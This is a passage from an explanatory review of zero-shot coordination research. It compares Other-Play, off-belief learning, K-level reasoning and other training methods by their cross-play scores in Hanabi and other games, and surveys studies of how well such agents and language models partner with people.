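The expected score is about 0.11 when *q*, the probability of choosing the 0.9 lever, is 0, about 0.25 when *q* is ½, and 0.9 when *q* is 1. Other-Play therefore trains the agent to pick the 0.9 lever. The agent scores a tenth of a point below the maximum in self-play, but it scores 0.9 with every other agent that Other-Play produces.

Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other method would give them a higher score if both used it. They assumed that the designers share no labels for the levers or colours, and that there is a single best answer for Other-Play to find.

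In Hanabi, Other-Play cost almost nothing in self-play:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The loss is small because the agents can have a good code without telling colours apart, for example by letting a rank hint mean "play this card". But Other-Play still allows many arbitrary codes. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change. Agents with the simplest networks played together almost perfectly, and the differences appeared as the networks grew.

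Yu and colleagues got the opposite result. When they added Other-Play to their three self-play methods, average cross-play scores fell each time, from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD and from 13.55 to 11.93 and 7.70 to 6.11 for the other two. Their SAD agents had started with much higher scores than Hu and colleagues' agents, which left less room for improvement but doesn't explain why the scores fell. The benefit of Other-Play seems to depend on details of training that neither study isolates.

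### When there is more than one best answer

The assumption of a single best answer fails even in a very small game. In a game from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), two players choose between two levers twice. They gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled.

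With no shared labels, the players can only pull a lever at random in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they don't match, they have to guess again, which is also worth 0 on average. If they do match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Either rule earns an extra point half of the time, so each is worth ½ to a pair that shares it. Relabelling the levers doesn't affect either rule, so both score the same under Other-Play, which may learn either one.

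A repeater paired with a switcher always fails in the second round if they succeed in the first, so they score −½ on average. If half of all training runs produce repeaters and half produce switchers, the average over pairs of runs is 0, no better than pulling levers at random throughout. Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play learned both rules in separate runs. SAD with Other-Play scores over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play, and they suggested that this gap might come from the flaw in the method rather than from imperfect training.

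They then fixed the flaw. Each designer trains a batch of Other-Play agents, uses a fixed function to give each agent a number based on the games it plays, and keeps the agent with the highest number. The function is a neural network with random weights, and every designer uses the same one, so they all end up with compatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method solves the problem as Hu and colleagues set it up, and it came close to the best possible score in both of their toy games.

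They still consider it a bad answer, because a random function that everybody has to share in advance is another arbitrary agreement, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. A better tie-breaker would be one that people might choose independently. "Repeat what worked" is simpler than "switch after success", so designers who all prefer simple rules could settle on it.

Sometimes no tie-breaker is satisfactory. In Treutlein and colleagues' second game, the two players can be told apart because they have different jobs in a later round. If their first pulls don't match, the best Other-Play strategies have one particular player switch while the other stays put, which guarantees a match next time. But nothing in the game determines which player should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players randomise again, but that scores lower, so no best solution to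 the original problem does it.

They concluded that the problem should be changed so that designers could share general ideas about training, but not code, parameters or random starting values. They admitted that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they did not formally define the new version.

### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tried to remove arbitrary codes altogether by changing what an agent infers from the past. The method starts with a fixed strategy π₀, usually one that picks legal moves at random, and produces a new strategy π₁:

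1. On each turn, the agent works out how likely each possible hidden card is, as if π₀ had chosen every past move. A random player's choices don't depend on what they want a partner to do, so a hint conveys only the colour or rank it names.
2. The agent picks the move with the highest expected score given those probabilities, on the assumption that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

The second step lets agents cooperate. An agent expects its partner to make good use of literal facts, so it's worth supplying them.

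In one toy game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline. A right guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns half a point. Alice can switch on a light bulb for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Partners trained together in self-play agree that the bulb means one animal and score 10. When partners from different training runs are paired, half of the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10, so the average score is about 0.

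Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as if it had been switched at random, so he learns nothing from it. A guess is then worth 0 on average, and he takes the half-point instead. Alice can foresee this, so using the bulb is worth 0.5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier in every run and with every partner from another run, so the team reliably scores 5, half of its self-play score.

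Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one possible result for a given π₀ and a given amount of smoothing, which makes agents split their choices evenly between equally good moves. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The last player's probabilities come from π₀, which is fixed, so only one strategy is possible for the last move. That determines the strategy for the move before it, and so on back to the first. In self-play, the last player's reading of a signal and the first player's use of it depend on each other, so neither is determined.

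One method for Hanabi uses a network trained to guess hidden hands from literal facts. During training, the agent makes each move both in the real game and in an imagined one where it holds a hand the network guessed, and it learns from what happens in the imagined game. This requires a simulator that can be set to any position, which is easy for a card game but may be impossible elsewhere.

The first level, which uses no conventions, averaged 20.92 in two-player self-play, about three points less than Other-Play's 24.14. It had information identifying both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Its cross-play score of 20.85 was almost as high as its self-play score.

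The researchers then repeated the process, using each level's strategy as the π₀ of the next, and this brought conventions back. A level 1 agent names a card's colour first in some positions and its rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a card it can safely play. A level 2 agent can infer something from that order, and each later level builds on these inferences. The conventions come from the game rather than from chance events in one training run. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 21.77 in cross-play for Other-Play on the same kind of network.

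The comparison is starker with three players, where every seat can hold a stranger:

| Method, three-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Other-Play's score fell by more than six points when all three players came from different training runs. The score for level 1 of off-belief learning fell by a tenth of a point, so it did better than Other-Play with separately trained partners, even though it scored 3.5 points lower when the players came from the same run.

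Designers who use off-belief learning don't need a list of the game's symmetries, but they have to agree on π₀ and the number of levels. A mismatch in levels hurts play, as when level 5 agents mistook a level 1 partner's colour hints for instructions. The proof that separate runs reach a single result also assumes perfect training. In the toy game, separate runs began to diverge at the higher levels, because some situations rarely came up and errors in them grew from one level to the next.

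Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. If both act at once, neither has a past move to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues have the players act in sequence without seeing each other's moves. Even then, the method doesn't find the best strategy in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so a lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 and the one that pays 0.9 is worth 0.09. The second player then chooses evenly among the nine levers that pay 1, the first does the same in anticipation, and they score about 0.11 on average. Other-Play scores 0.9 in the same game.

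### Reasoning in levels

K-level reasoning is an older idea from experiments on how people play unfamiliar games. A level 1 player chooses the best reply to someone who acts at random, a level 2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. It resembles off-belief learning, except that a level 1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random, while an off-belief agent expects its partner to play sensibly from now on.

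That difference is enough to prevent cooperation in the pet game. If Bob picks one of his three options at random, his choice is worth about 0.17 points on average whether or not Alice shows him the pet, so she ends the game for a single point. Hu and colleagues tested a closely related method, in which each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Its agents ended the game at first, then went straight to arbitrary light-bulb codes at higher levels.

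K-level reasoning also did badly in Hanabi at first. In the Other-Play paper, ten levels were trained one after another, and the tenth averaged 6.54 in self-play and 2.05 in cross-play.

Cui and colleagues got agents from separate runs to play well together by training all the levels at the same time. When they trained five levels in sequence, for 24 hours each, the top level averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. Pairs from different runs lost all their lives in about 20% of games, although this varied widely from run to run, compared with 0.4% for pairs that had trained together. When all the levels trained at once for a single day, the top level averaged 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with partners from other runs, and pairs from different runs lost all their lives in 0.6% of games.

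Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to training against a partner that is still changing. An agent that trains against a finished partner has time to learn its private habits. With a changing partner, any habit the agent exploits soon disappears, and a mixture of all the partner's successive versions looks more random than any one of them. The agent can then rely only on the literal content of hints, which doesn't change.

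They then trained one more agent to play with all the levels at once, with extra weight on the top two. It averaged 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play, less than a point below the best self-play score in their comparison. The method doesn't need a list of symmetries or a simulator that can jump to imagined positions. Designers still have to agree on the random starting player and on how they build the levels.

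In the lever game, K-level reasoning fails at the first step. With a random partner, each of the nine levers that pay 1 has an expected payoff of 0.1, and the tenth lever has an expected payoff of 0.09, so a level 1 player picks one of the nine. Which one it picks depends on chance during training, and players at higher levels copy that choice.

### Training with many partners

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separates methods that keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions from methods that train an agent with a diverse population of partners. Training with diverse partners is meant to prepare the agent for many of the odd habits that partners will have.

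While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, pairing the agents within each group at random. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own group and about 20 with partners from the other. The two groups used colour hints in completely different ways, but they could still score about 20 together because they seldom gave any. The researchers found the agents hard to play with.

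Training with a population of partners helps only if they differ in the right ways. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with partners that followed hand-written rules based on human play. Most agents learned to play well only with partners they had met in training, but training with one particular rule-based partner led to a much more general strategy.

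Yu and colleagues found a substitute that needs less compute than a population. They trained agents by ordinary self-play for 400 rounds, then for another 100 replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random legal ones, so the agent could no longer count on its partner following the code exactly. Cross-play scores rose for all three methods, from 13.55 to 15.72 and from 7.70 to 11.38 for the first two, and from 14.12 to 14.70 for SAD. The agents also did better with partners from the other two methods. Random moves worked better than replacing moves with the partner's worst or second-best option.

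Training with a population assumes that future partners will resemble the population. Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to show the problem. Suppose an agent trains with many self-play agents, each of which always pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1. The agent's best reply is to pull one of those nine, which earns 0.11 on average. It will never pull the 0.9 lever, because none of its partners do. Training with diverse but badly chosen partners teaches the agent its best reply to them, but if the designers had all trained their agents to pull the 0.9 lever, each pair would have earned 0.9.

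Most of this work has tested pairs. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the cooking game Overcooked, a common test for cooperating pairs, to larger groups. It divided three or five players into a team that knew each other and a group of strangers. Agents trained for this setting were better than self-play agents at working with their own team and the strangers at the same time.

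### Where the scores stand

The remedies have nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in two-player Hanabi when both players use the same one, but they do less well with partners trained by other methods. Hu and colleagues built two such partners for the off-belief study. "Rank Bot" is an Other-Play agent that names a card's rank to tell its partner to play it. "Color Bot" names the colour instead, because the researchers rewarded it for colour hints early in training.

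| Method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| K-level with a final best reply | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 |

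Other-Play's score of 22.81 with Rank Bot overstates how well it plays with outside partners, since Rank Bot is one of its own runs. With Color Bot, it scored 4.05. From level 2 to level 4, off-belief learning's scores rose steadily with Color Bot and fell with Rank Bot, while its cross-play score kept rising. So an agent can improve in cross-play while becoming less flexible. The K-level agent has a slightly lower cross-play score than level 4 of off-belief learning, but its scores with the two bots are the most even.

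Cross-play between runs of one program also reveals little about what happens when two teams write their own programs from the same description, as Treutlein and colleagues wanted. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, studied this with Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the 11 versions that failed to reach a minimum self-play score of 5.

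With the remaining eleven, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, well within the margin of error. This suggests that the usual, easier test is good enough for Other-Play. But the same team wrote all the versions and chose what to vary, so the result is better evidence about small coding choices than about two groups who understand a description differently. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of zero-shot coordination. Each agent took up to nine hours to train.

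One of those details, the entropy bonus, may matter more than previously thought. Many training algorithms include this small reward for keeping choices random, which stops agents from settling too early on one course of action. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in any purely cooperative game, a large enough bonus makes an idealised learner arrive at the same joint strategy from any starting point. Separate runs are then fully compatible, and the strategy treats symmetrical options alike without designers having to list the symmetries. Randomness lowers the self-play score, but the paper reports that designers can often recover the loss by having the trained agents always take their most likely action. In tests on Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai, the size of the bonus had a very large effect on cross-play, and the paper claims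 a new record for Hanabi cross-play between training runs.

If that result holds up, ordinary self-play with one setting turned up does better than several methods designed for the purpose. The paper also gives examples of games where it can't find the best compatible strategy, and the lever game appears to be another. With a very large bonus, both players pull all ten levers almost equally often. A lever that pays 1 then earns slightly more than the odd one, so the players slightly favour the nine levers that pay 1. When they afterwards take only their most likely action, those nine are tied. The runs are perfectly compatible but score only about 0.11.

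## How well do machine partners play with people?

Agents from separate off-belief training runs average more than 23 points together, but people don't learn Hanabi by that method or any of the competing methods. The first scores with people were much lower. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects the published results. SAD with the prediction task averages about 24 points with copies of itself but had averaged only 9.2 with people. With Other-Play added, it averaged 15.8 with people.

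Those early experiments were small. Each person played one game with each agent, and the games used only two different shuffles of the deck. In larger experiments with hundreds of people, agents with hand-written rules based on principles of ordinary conversation had averaged about 15. Learned agents had not clearly become better partners than hand-written ones.

### Equal scores and a clear favourite

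Siu and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent by having 29 adults play with both an Other-Play agent and SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that averages 23.0 points when paired with a copy of itself. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order. Participants filled in a questionnaire after every game and compared the two agents at the end. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

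Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they trusted more and which understood them better. The exception was a question about mental effort. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

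Some people preferred the partner they had scored worse with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The nineteen participants who rated their own experience above 5 on a 7-point scale gave Other-Play much worse ratings than the other ten did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner's moves follow no system they know.

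The study doesn't prove that the two agents score equally well with people. Hanabi scores vary a lot, and one participant's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points over three games, so a study of 29 people could easily miss a real difference of a point or two. The study also had only one agent of each kind, so its findings about Other-Play may not apply to other learned agents. No one played with another person, so we can't tell how either agent compares with a human stranger. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes that comparison. Its 94 participants each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent, as part of a project to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

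### What people hold against a partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. They had a large collection of agents play each other, 125 games per pairing, and measured how each one behaved. They then chose eight agents for 241 people to play with. Three were trained with off-belief learning, two with other methods for playing with unfamiliar partners (Other-Play and the related Any-Play), two followed hand-written rules, and one moved at random.

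Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers ignored the first game with each. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score. After each set of games, they answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

The three off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above Other-Play and Any-Play. This answered a question left open in 2021 by showing that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings. Siu and colleagues read this as agreeing with their first study, but people in that study had clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from the participants, since most of the 2021 group were experienced players, who disliked Other-Play most, while the 2025 group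 came mainly from a university laboratory's general volunteer pool.

The table gives the correlation between the teamwork rating and several measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
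| Agent's score with other runs of its method (learned agents only) | – | 0.23 |
| Agent's score with a pool of unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's moves track the other's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The team's score was a weak predictor of people's ratings, accounting for only about 4% of the variation when the random agent is left out. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other agents predict its rating better than its scores with people do, but the evidence for that is thin. Self-play scores predict ratings better only if the random agent is included, and the figure for scores with other runs of the same method leaves out the rule-based agents. Skill with unrelated agents most clearly failed to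 predict ratings. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest scores with the mixed pool, at about 16 points, but people rated both of them poorly.

Most of these measures have one value per agent, so each gives only eight values to compare with hundreds of ratings. The agents also differ from one another in many ways at once, so the correlations can't show which difference people noticed.

Better evidence comes from a button that let players mark their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent had enough information to know that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the cases where they marked a discard, the agent had thrown away a card it knew was playable. Such moves made up only about 1% of moves or less in games between agents, so players marked them disproportionately often.

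Siu and colleagues also estimate that an agent's teamwork rating falls by nine points for each extra percentage point of its moves that discard a known playable card. The seven agents they tested made this mistake in at most 0.5% of their moves, so the human players never experienced a difference as large as a full percentage point. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to people, even when those moves are good. That might lower the team's score with a partner who would have understood them.

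### Whether a partner seems to be on your side

People also judge what a partner is trying to do. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this with 501 people and a game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. A player earns a point for each coin they take, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

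McKee and colleagues trained selfish agents to pursue only their own reward and cooperative agents to pursue both players' rewards. They also made a clumsy version of each, which replaced half of its moves with random ones. In the first study, people rated the cooperative agents as much warmer and the agents without random moves as more competent. They preferred both cooperative agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it took fewer of their coins.

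In the third study, 301 people each played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their score did. The choice is stronger evidence of preference than a questionnaire answer, since it determined how they played the next round.

Players of Coins have partly opposed interests, so an agent can selfishly lower the other player's score. Hanabi partners share one score, so a partner can't be selfish in this way. Still, a person whose hints go unanswered can't easily tell whether the partner is uncooperative or interprets hints by a different convention, so similar feelings might lie behind some of the complaints about Other-Play.

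### Cooking with a model of a person

If agents play badly with people because they have trained only with other agents, they might do better if they trained with something more like a person. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) tested this idea in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players prepare soups in a shared kitchen. Both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has to signal hidden information, but they still have to coordinate their movements and divide the work.

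Carroll and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate recorded human play, then trained agents to cooperate with it. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but they did much worse with the human model than the agents trained with it. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when the partners were real people. The researchers attributed the gains from training with the human model to agents adapting to what their partner was doing. They also gave a planning program a model of its partner, which helped only when the model matched the partner exactly.

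Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, uses no data from human games. Designers train a group of agents by self-play, save copies from different stages of training, and then train one agent to play with all of them. That agent practices with partners of different habits and skill levels, and in earlier tests it worked well with people in Overcooked.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a human player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions to the tomato soup, which makes it worthless. All the partners in the agent's training group had learned to maximise the score, and none preferred a less profitable soup. The paper recommends adding partners with such preferences to the group.

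Some agents have done as well as human partners in Overcooked. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In one ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner and scored significantly higher with only one agent, CoMeDi (p = 0.045). With four agents tested, at least one would get a result that strong by chance about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that CoMeDi is a better partner than an expert.

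### Starting from a human bidding system

Another way to make an agent compatible with people is to train it on a system they already use, and many bridge players share the same published bidding systems. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) first trained a network on a million deals that the program WBridge5 had bid using the Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system for casual partnerships. The network correctly predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls on new deals.

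They then used search to improve this network. For each candidate call, the search deals the hidden cards at random many times and keeps mainly the deals that fit the bidding so far. It simulates the rest of the auction, scores the final contract by double-dummy analysis, and raises the probability of the calls that score better. They trained the network on the search's output and repeated the process.

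The result depends on who plays the partner in these simulated auctions. In the version meant for people, the partner was always the original imitation of WBridge5. If the agent invented a bid that this partner would misread, the auction ended in a bad contract, so the search gave the bid a lower score. In a second version, the partner was a copy of the agent and changed along with it.

| Version | Gain as a partner for WBridge5 | Gain as a pair against WBridge5 |
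|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained with the fixed partner | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Trained with its own copy | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The figures are IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals, and the trained agents also searched while bidding. The middle column compares each agent with a second WBridge5 in the same seat. Training with a copy raised the pair's result by 0.29 IMPs but lowered it by 0.36 when the partner was WBridge5. The copy-trained agent was still a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than a second WBridge5. Lockhart and colleagues attribute this to its human-like starting point and small training steps, which kept it from drifting into a completely different bidding system.

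They then tested the first version, without search during bidding, as a partner for one human expert. The expert played each of 32 deals eight times against WBridge5 opponents, once in each seat with the agent as partner and once in each seat with WBridge5 as partner. The order was random, and the expert tried to ignore anything remembered from earlier plays. The expert's side scored 0.97 IMPs more per deal with the agent than with WBridge5, with a standard error of 0.76.

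The gain is about 1.3 standard errors, so the true average could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.5 IMPs to a gain of about 2.5. If the two programs were equally good partners, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in five. The same version, playing without search, had gained only 0.28 IMPs per deal as WBridge5's partner. If its true gain with the expert were that small, the researchers would have needed roughly 900 deals to distinguish it from zero. The test does make a serious clash of bidding systems unlikely, since a pair that regularly misread each other's bids would lose heavily.

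More deals with the same expert wouldn't show how the agent plays with anyone else. The expert was one of the paper's authors and had agreed to bid by the system the agent had learned. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many games in which everyone follows the same conventions, so it doesn't suit a group of players with different habits.

Later programs have become stronger without new tests of this kind. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that, partnered with a copy of itself, beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs a deal over 1,000 deals. Its training started from the same WBridge5 data, and without that step it couldn't beat WBridge5. Kita and colleagues knew of no program that consistently outplayed top human players at bridge.

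### Keeping a clone human while making it stronger

A behavioural clone is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. It learns to predict the move a player made from what that player saw. Training an agent with real people would take far too many games, so researchers train the agent with a clone instead.

Clones are poor partners, though, and often play worse than the average of the people they copy. The Hanabi clone in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. It had also learned nothing about positions that people rarely reach. An agent that trains with a clone for long enough may find strange moves that the clone happens to respond to well. Those moves would baffle a real person, who might stop playing normally or even quit.

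Hu and colleagues use a method called piKL to make play stronger while keeping it recognisably human. If *h*(*a*) is the probability that the clone gives to a move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the score that a search predicts after that move, then the probability of choosing the move is proportional to

*h*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

The number λ sets how much the search can override the clone. Suppose the clone plays a safe card 80% of the time and gives a hint 20% of the time, and the search predicts that the hint is worth one point more. With λ at 10, the hint's probability rises only to about 22%. With λ at 1 it rises to 40%, and with λ at 0.5 to 65%. A move that the clone makes one time in a thousand would need an advantage of nearly seven points to become as likely as the safe card at λ = 1. The agent therefore picks better moves from among those people make, and takes a very unusual one only if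 the predicted gain is very large.

Hu and colleagues used this rule in three steps, and called the combination piKL3:

1. They generated games in which each player had a randomly chosen λ and trained a new model on them, which gave them human-like partners of different strengths. With their own copies, these averaged between about 21.8 and 22.7 points.
2. They trained an agent to play as well as possible with these partners, with a penalty for moves the original clone considered unlikely.
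3. During real games, they added a search that stayed close to the trained agent but could overrule it when it was about to make a serious mistake in an unfamiliar position.

Two large experiments tested piKL3 with people. In the first, players of varied skill teamed up with partners they didn't know, without discussion or practice games, and piKL3 was a better partner than human experts. In the second, experts played repeatedly with piKL3 and with an agent trained in the usual way with a clone, and they scored higher with piKL3. These results are the best evidence that a machine can be a good Hanabi partner for strangers. Unlike Other-Play, piKL3 had learned from human games at every step. The human experts in the first experiment were also playing with strangers, so that result doesn't show that piKL3 would do better than a human partner whose habits a player knows well.

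### Standing in for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and different studies use different people, so their results are hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* as a standard substitute for such experiments. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players use the community's published conventions. They then used these games to build four "human proxies".

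Each proxy began as a clone. The clones were fragile, losing all three lives in about 70% of three-player games. The researchers then trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone's choices. The resulting three-player proxies lost all their lives in only 0.27% of games, and the two-player proxies averaged about 22.8 points.

Other researchers can register an agent for the challenge and have it play 1,000 games with the proxies through a website. They can use 3,079 of the human games for training, but they can't download the proxies, so nobody can train an agent to suit them. The table gives average scores with the proxies, with medians in brackets. A game counts as zero if the team loses all three lives.

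| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Trained with a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone with further penalised self-play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of the conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
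| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone only | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning, which uses no human games, did better than every method that learned from the released human games. Human data does help when there is enough of it. An agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with a clone of the entire collection averaged 22.59. Off-belief agents may also have an advantage with these particular proxies, because at higher levels they learn to treat a colour hint as an instruction to play, as people on hanab.live do.

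Other-Play's median score was 19 but its average was only 13.91, because it cooperated well in many games and lost all its points in many others. Fictitious Co-Play did poorly even though its group contained 144 saved agents. Its earlier success in Overcooked may not carry over to a game where partners depend on each other for hidden information, though Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent.

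All these scores depend on how closely the proxies resemble people. In positions from new games, the two-player proxies chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, a few percentage points less than the clones they started from. The human's move was among their four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

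Average figures like these can hide the loss of rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents, such as playing a card after a colour hint, but lost those found only among people. The lost conventions include the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get a partner to play another. People rarely make such plays, so a model can get them wrong and still predict human moves well. Penalising a proxy for moving away from its clone wouldn't restore a convention the clone had already lost. If the proxies lack the finesse, an agent that can't understand one won't lose points for it in the challenge, but may disappoint an experienced human partner.

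People also change as they play. Participants in the first study by Siu and colleagues scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. A proxy can respond to its partner's earlier actions in a game, but it has no memory of them in the next game.

### Language models as partners

Language models have scored below experienced people at Hanabi, even though they are trained on a great deal of human writing and the hanab.live community publishes its conventions online. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2025 and earlier, with ten games at each team size from two to five. Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others less than 10. The best averaged 15 to 18, depending on the setting, compared with the 18 to 23 that the researchers give for experienced people.

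The researchers also varied the instructions. One version described only the current position. Another listed the possible identities of every card, gave general advice on Hanabi strategy and asked the model to work out probabilities step by step. The longer version helped most of the reasoning models but made all but one of the others worse, evidently because they couldn't apply the advice reliably.

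When Ramesh and colleagues paired different models, the team's score fell between what the weaker and stronger models each scored with copies of themselves. Self-play agents from different runs, by contrast, often score far worse when paired. The models had not trained together on Hanabi, so they could not have developed private conventions. But they also played worse than self-play agents, so they may have had fewer conventions to disagree about.

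The DeepSeek-R1 results from the proxy challenge are a more direct test of human conventions. In the two-player game, describing the community's conventions in the instructions raised the model's average score from 5.43 to 9.91, which suggests that it was not already using them without being told. Even with the description, the median score was zero, so the team lost all its lives in at least half of the games. In the three-player game, the description made almost no difference, but the model did better than every other agent in the table that played this version. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games for each of these results.

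Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, far more than it scored with the proxies. But they gave credit for cards played before a team lost its last life, while the challenge gives such teams zero. The two figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar partner and how much from the scoring.

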